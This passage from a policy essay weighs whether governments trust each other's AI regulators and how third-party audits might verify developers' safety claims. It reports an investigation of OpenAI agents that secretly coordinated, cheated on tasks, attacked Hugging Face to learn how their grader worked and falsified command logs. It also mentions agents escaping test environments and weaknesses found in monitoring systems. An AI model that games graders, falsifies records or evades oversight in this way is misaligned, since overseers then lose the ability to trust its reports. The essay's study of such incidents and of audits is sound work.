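None of these federal moves is a statute, so SB 53 still stands. But a state can weaken its own law without a court order. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC, which opposes preemption, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

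California Attorney General Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general who opposed a clause in a defence bill to preempt state AI laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). In September 2026, 26 of them asked Congress for uniform incident reporting with public findings, and for AI safety bodies that operate "independently of commercial incentives" (Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026)).

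Congress could restrict state disclosure laws. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It isn't clear whether "new" would include SB 53, which is already in force. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed in November that state laws more protective than the bill should survive, but someone would have to decide which laws qualify. A draft described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks under a federal standard and bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at model development.

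A rival government might trust a federal disclosure duty less than SB 53 if only federal prosecutors could enforce it, though a federal duty could serve American readers well because it would apply in every state. In October 2026 the Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, whose founding memo says that American leadership in AI must "be safeguarded against compromise". National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. The task force has also absorbed the staff and open cases of an AI task force announced in January, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The earlier task force was apparently the one created to challenge state AI laws.

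The memo includes corporate fraud among the task force's targets, and one of the task force's leaders said the department would press companies to maintain internal safeguards, so the task force may well pursue American developers. But it now has to both protect America's lead in AI and coordinate cases against the companies responsible for that lead.

The companies have promised to regulate themselves under a voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Mondaq (2026) describes their executives' meeting with Trump as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight. A voluntary accord adds no penalty for lying, so it gives foreign governments little reason to change their minds.

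### The European Commission

The Commission is the EU's executive, so it can't be independent of the executive. The same body that would fine an American developer for a misleading answer also negotiates tariffs with Washington. In September 2025 it delayed a fine for Google by several days, reportedly after its trade commissioner objected, and then imposed €2.95 billion. Trump threatened trade retaliation the same day. Pressure didn't stop that fine, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether pressure had reduced a fine or kept an investigation from starting.

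European courts limit the Commission's power to punish companies. In 2022 judges annulled a €1.06 billion fine on the chipmaker Intel, and the EU's highest court upheld that decision two years later. A developer can therefore give the Commission an embarrassing answer with less fear of an arbitrary penalty. Judicial review is much less useful when the Commission decides not to act, because judges can cancel a fine more easily than they can make officials pursue a company.

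Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so the EU has little reason to lie on their behalf. A Chinese official could reasonably give more weight to a Commission finding about OpenAI than to a statement from Washington, though Europe and the United States are allies. The EU has more reason to protect Mistral AI, which is French. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers. The Commission has punished major European companies before, including Volkswagen and BMW, which it fined €875 million in 2021 for colluding over emissions technology, but it hasn't yet had to decide whether to punish Mistral for a misleading answer.

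### China

China has punished its technology companies more than its political system might suggest. Its market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, in 2021 for abusing its market power. A year later, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for breaking data and cybersecurity laws. Didi's troubles began when it sold shares in New York despite the CAC's concerns about its data. The case is good evidence that the CAC will punish a company for risking the exposure of Chinese data to foreigners, but it doesn't show whether the CAC would punish a company for deceiving foreigners.

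Luckin Coffee, a Chinese company then listed in New York, is a closer test. It invented more than $300 million of sales. In September 2020 Chinese regulators fined Luckin and firms that had helped it about $9 million in total, roughly a twentieth of the $180 million penalty that the US Securities and Exchange Commission later obtained. China did act against a company that had misled foreign investors, but it also had a reason to, because the scandal made it harder for other Chinese companies to raise money abroad.

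China does much worse on independence. The CAC and the office of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission are one organisation with two names. In 2017 the president of the Supreme People's Court told judges to reject Western ideas such as judicial independence. If Party leaders wanted a false statement about a Chinese model to stand, neither the regulator nor a court could realistically overrule them.

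Insiders who raise concerns also have little protection. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus, and they withdrew the reprimand only after his death. An engineer who discovered that an AI agent had escaped might well keep quiet for fear of similar treatment.

Other Party leaders could in theory punish officials who let companies lie, much as Soviet leaders removed Khrushchev. This check is hard for foreigners to see, and it is probably weaker than it was because Xi Jinping has concentrated power and abolished the presidential term limit.

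### How Beijing and Washington read each other

Recent Chinese criticism has targeted American companies' motives more than laws such as SB 53. After Amodei called for slower development and continued chip restrictions, the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times. China Daily compared the American companies' proposed coordination to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. People who see a call for caution as an attempt to contain China could see a safety report the same way, regardless of how severely the law punishes false statements in it.

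Chinese readers may also overlook California's independence from the federal government. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's summary of American rules, in a report for a China-based organisation, mentions federal memoranda and a federal standards centre but not SB 53, which had been in force for ten months. One passage is weak evidence, but a Chinese official who thinks of American regulation as federal will judge it by Trump's interests rather than Bonta's.

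Beijing is more receptive to warnings about loss of control. On 14 September China released an updated AI safety framework, drafted under the CAC's guidance, which warned that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", the same danger Amodei had described. China Daily's editorial also said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". Beijing may therefore be more willing to consider reports of escaped agents than claims about what a model can do.

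American officials also have reasons for doubt. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports but that China's progress came from self-reliance (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). In October, China's commerce ministry opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). An official in Washington could reasonably conclude that the Chinese government defends its companies before it looks at the evidence.

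Either government could answer such doubts by punishing one of its own developers for misleading the other country, and by publishing the findings. Neither seems to have done so yet.

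## Can independent audits reduce the need to trust the home state?

If neither the US nor China will punish its own developers for misleading the other government, both governments could ask for outside auditors to check the developers' claims. An auditor can compare a claim such as "our agents have never left the test environment" with the company's logs, repeat some of its tests and question the staff who ran them. These checks can catch honest mistakes as well as lies. But a foreign government then has to trust the auditor, so it will want to know who chose the auditor, who pays it, and who can dismiss it if it finds problems.

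### Auditors that the company hires

Illinois became the first American state to make such audits compulsory when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. However, the audit rules don't stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked, so the result can affect whether the auditor is hired again. If an auditor charges $3 million a year and hopes to keep a client for five more years, it could lose $15 million in fees by writing a harsh report.

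Every year, the auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks, model reports and false statements, which includes looking for false claims about catastrophic risk. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident, because that duty is in a different part of the act. As in California, a company with weak safeguards can comply by describing them accurately.

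In an Illinois audit, the auditors can see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but the company can make them read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. Illinois officials also get the redacted report, and if they ask for more, the company can withhold trade secrets and security details. A foreign ministry may therefore learn almost as much from the audit as Illinois does.

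California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors but don't seem to require any developer to hire one. From 2029, the first allows only auditors on a state register to sell or carry out the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. Auditors can't seek a job with that company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have banned them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. According to Mondaq, auditors must keep their records for at least ten years, which could help a later investigation.

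The second law, SB 813, has the state designate "independent verification organizations" that are qualified to assess AI models. The office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls this a voluntary framework. An early version gave developers an incentive to take part: if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) does not mention this incentive in its summary of the final law.

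The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Both arrangements are voluntary, so the companies mostly control who comes in, what they see and how long they stay. Embedded evaluators could still learn more than a yearly auditor. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

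### Six days inside OpenAI

The outside investigation of OpenAI's July incident shows what such access can achieve. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved.

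For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a much larger one. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this they estimated that they had transcripts from the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

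If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts behind 10% of the messages, checking a random sample of 100 messages would almost certainly have exposed the gap. But OpenAI also supplied the messages, so the check would have missed anything the company had removed from both the messages and the transcripts. A government that receives a written filing can't make this kind of check.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had shared an improvised message board. Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve as instructed. Within hours they worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers.

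METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had made the record show one command while a different one ran. These cases were small experiments, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. Even an honest company could therefore give its auditor false logs without knowing it.

OpenAI had also set or agreed to limits on the investigation. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, and it didn't examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. It therefore can't help a foreign government interpret the 80 losses of control that OpenAI later reported to California. METR also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, for which the company had engaged other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

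OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR protected readers to some extent by stating on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. METR caught its AI assistants making errors and couldn't rule out that they had lied.

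METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. An unpaid investigator can still depend on a company that controls access. METR acknowledged that it needs good relationships with AI companies and worried that a damaging report might discourage them from inviting investigators again. It says this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its findings.

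A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that lawmakers consider making this compulsory after severe incidents. Investigators would then not need an invitation, but they would work for an American agency, so Beijing would again have to trust the home state.

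### What can an auditor rule out?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly judge only a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

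Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows. But they had little to gain by admitting that the highest levels can't yet be achieved. This limit means that no auditor can currently assure Beijing that an American developer isn't hiding something important, even if Beijing trusts the auditor completely.

A weaker audit can still be useful to a government that thinks the auditor is strict. In the earlier group of 200 companies, suppose that 95 safe and 60 unsafe companies claim they can contain their models. An auditor checks every claim and confirms 95% of the true ones. The table shows how much the auditor's approval should raise a government's belief that a company is safe.

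| False claims the reader expects the auditor to confirm | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 61% | 28% |
| 90% | 63% | 29% |
| 60% | 71% | 39% |
| 30% | 83% | 56% |

A rival that expects the auditor to protect its client will learn almost nothing from the audit, even if the auditor is strict.

Brundage and colleagues suggest making auditors stricter by having them disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry, and by using standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They also recommend a nonprofit body to supervise auditors, with government-approved standards. These measures would probably reassure an ally, but a rival could reasonably object that they give the home state more influence over the auditors. California's register raises the same problem, because the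 state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, and an auditor that depends on its registration might hesitate to embarrass the state.

### Finding an auditor that Beijing would believe

SB 315 doesn't require the auditor to be American, so a developer could hire a firm from Switzerland or Singapore. If several governments published lists of auditors they trusted, a developer could choose one that appeared on most of the lists and satisfy those governments with a single audit. But SB 315 also lets developers restrict an auditor's access to protect US national security, and a developer could use this to keep the auditor's foreign staff from seeing its most important logs.

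A foreign government could also send its own experts. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and the Commission can have independent experts test a model on its behalf. An auditor chosen by the Commission has less reason to please the developer, but only governments with a valuable market can insist on such tests.

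Joint testing by several countries' AI institutes might persuade governments that have no such leverage. British and American testers have already looked for weaknesses in the same companies' safeguards. If each institute independently had a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability, the chance of both missing it would be 9%. If they used the same tests on the same version of the model, that chance could be close to 30%. Kenya might accept the two institutes' findings, but China would probably treat institutes from allied countries as a single source.

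Brazil and Argentina, rivals that had both run secretive nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends Brazilians to inspect Argentine nuclear sites and Argentines to inspect Brazilian ones. China and the United States could likewise each appoint half of an audit team, or each strike names from a list of candidates from other countries.

Such a team may soon have more to check. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to agree on limits to the pace of development and have third parties verify them. Chinese developers would have little reason to trust verifiers chosen only by American companies.

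Washington would mainly object that a Chinese inspector might learn how to break into a power grid or copy a training method. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions, such as reading documents on site under a confidentiality agreement. That reply is weaker between rival states, because an American court could do little to an inspector who had gone home to Beijing. An audit firm with offices and clients in both countries would have more to lose from a leak.

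They also suggest letting AI systems summarise material too sensitive to share. Given METR's experience, neither government should rely on these summaries unless people check a sample of them.

To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving outsiders relative figures instead of exact ones. For example, a company might tell an auditor that the share of its computing power going to internal use had doubled, without revealing the total. They accept that this can't fully protect a company whose practices look bad, but that is a weak reason to refuse an audit.

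Inspectors from the rival state may not need to read the logs themselves. Suppose an American developer numbers every test run and gives the auditors a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. Chinese officials then choose 1,000 runs at random, and auditors from a third country read those logs on site. The auditors tell the officials only how many agents escaped the test environment, not how they did it. If agents had escaped in 1% of all runs, the sample would almost certainly include at least one escape.

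The company could still leave runs off the list, and fingerprints wouldn't help if an agent had falsified the log before the company fingerprinted it. Auditors could look for missing runs by comparing the list with records of computing and electricity use, although the company holds many of those records too. Chinese developers would have to accept the same procedure, and Beijing may be no more willing than Washington to let foreigners see how its companies test their models.
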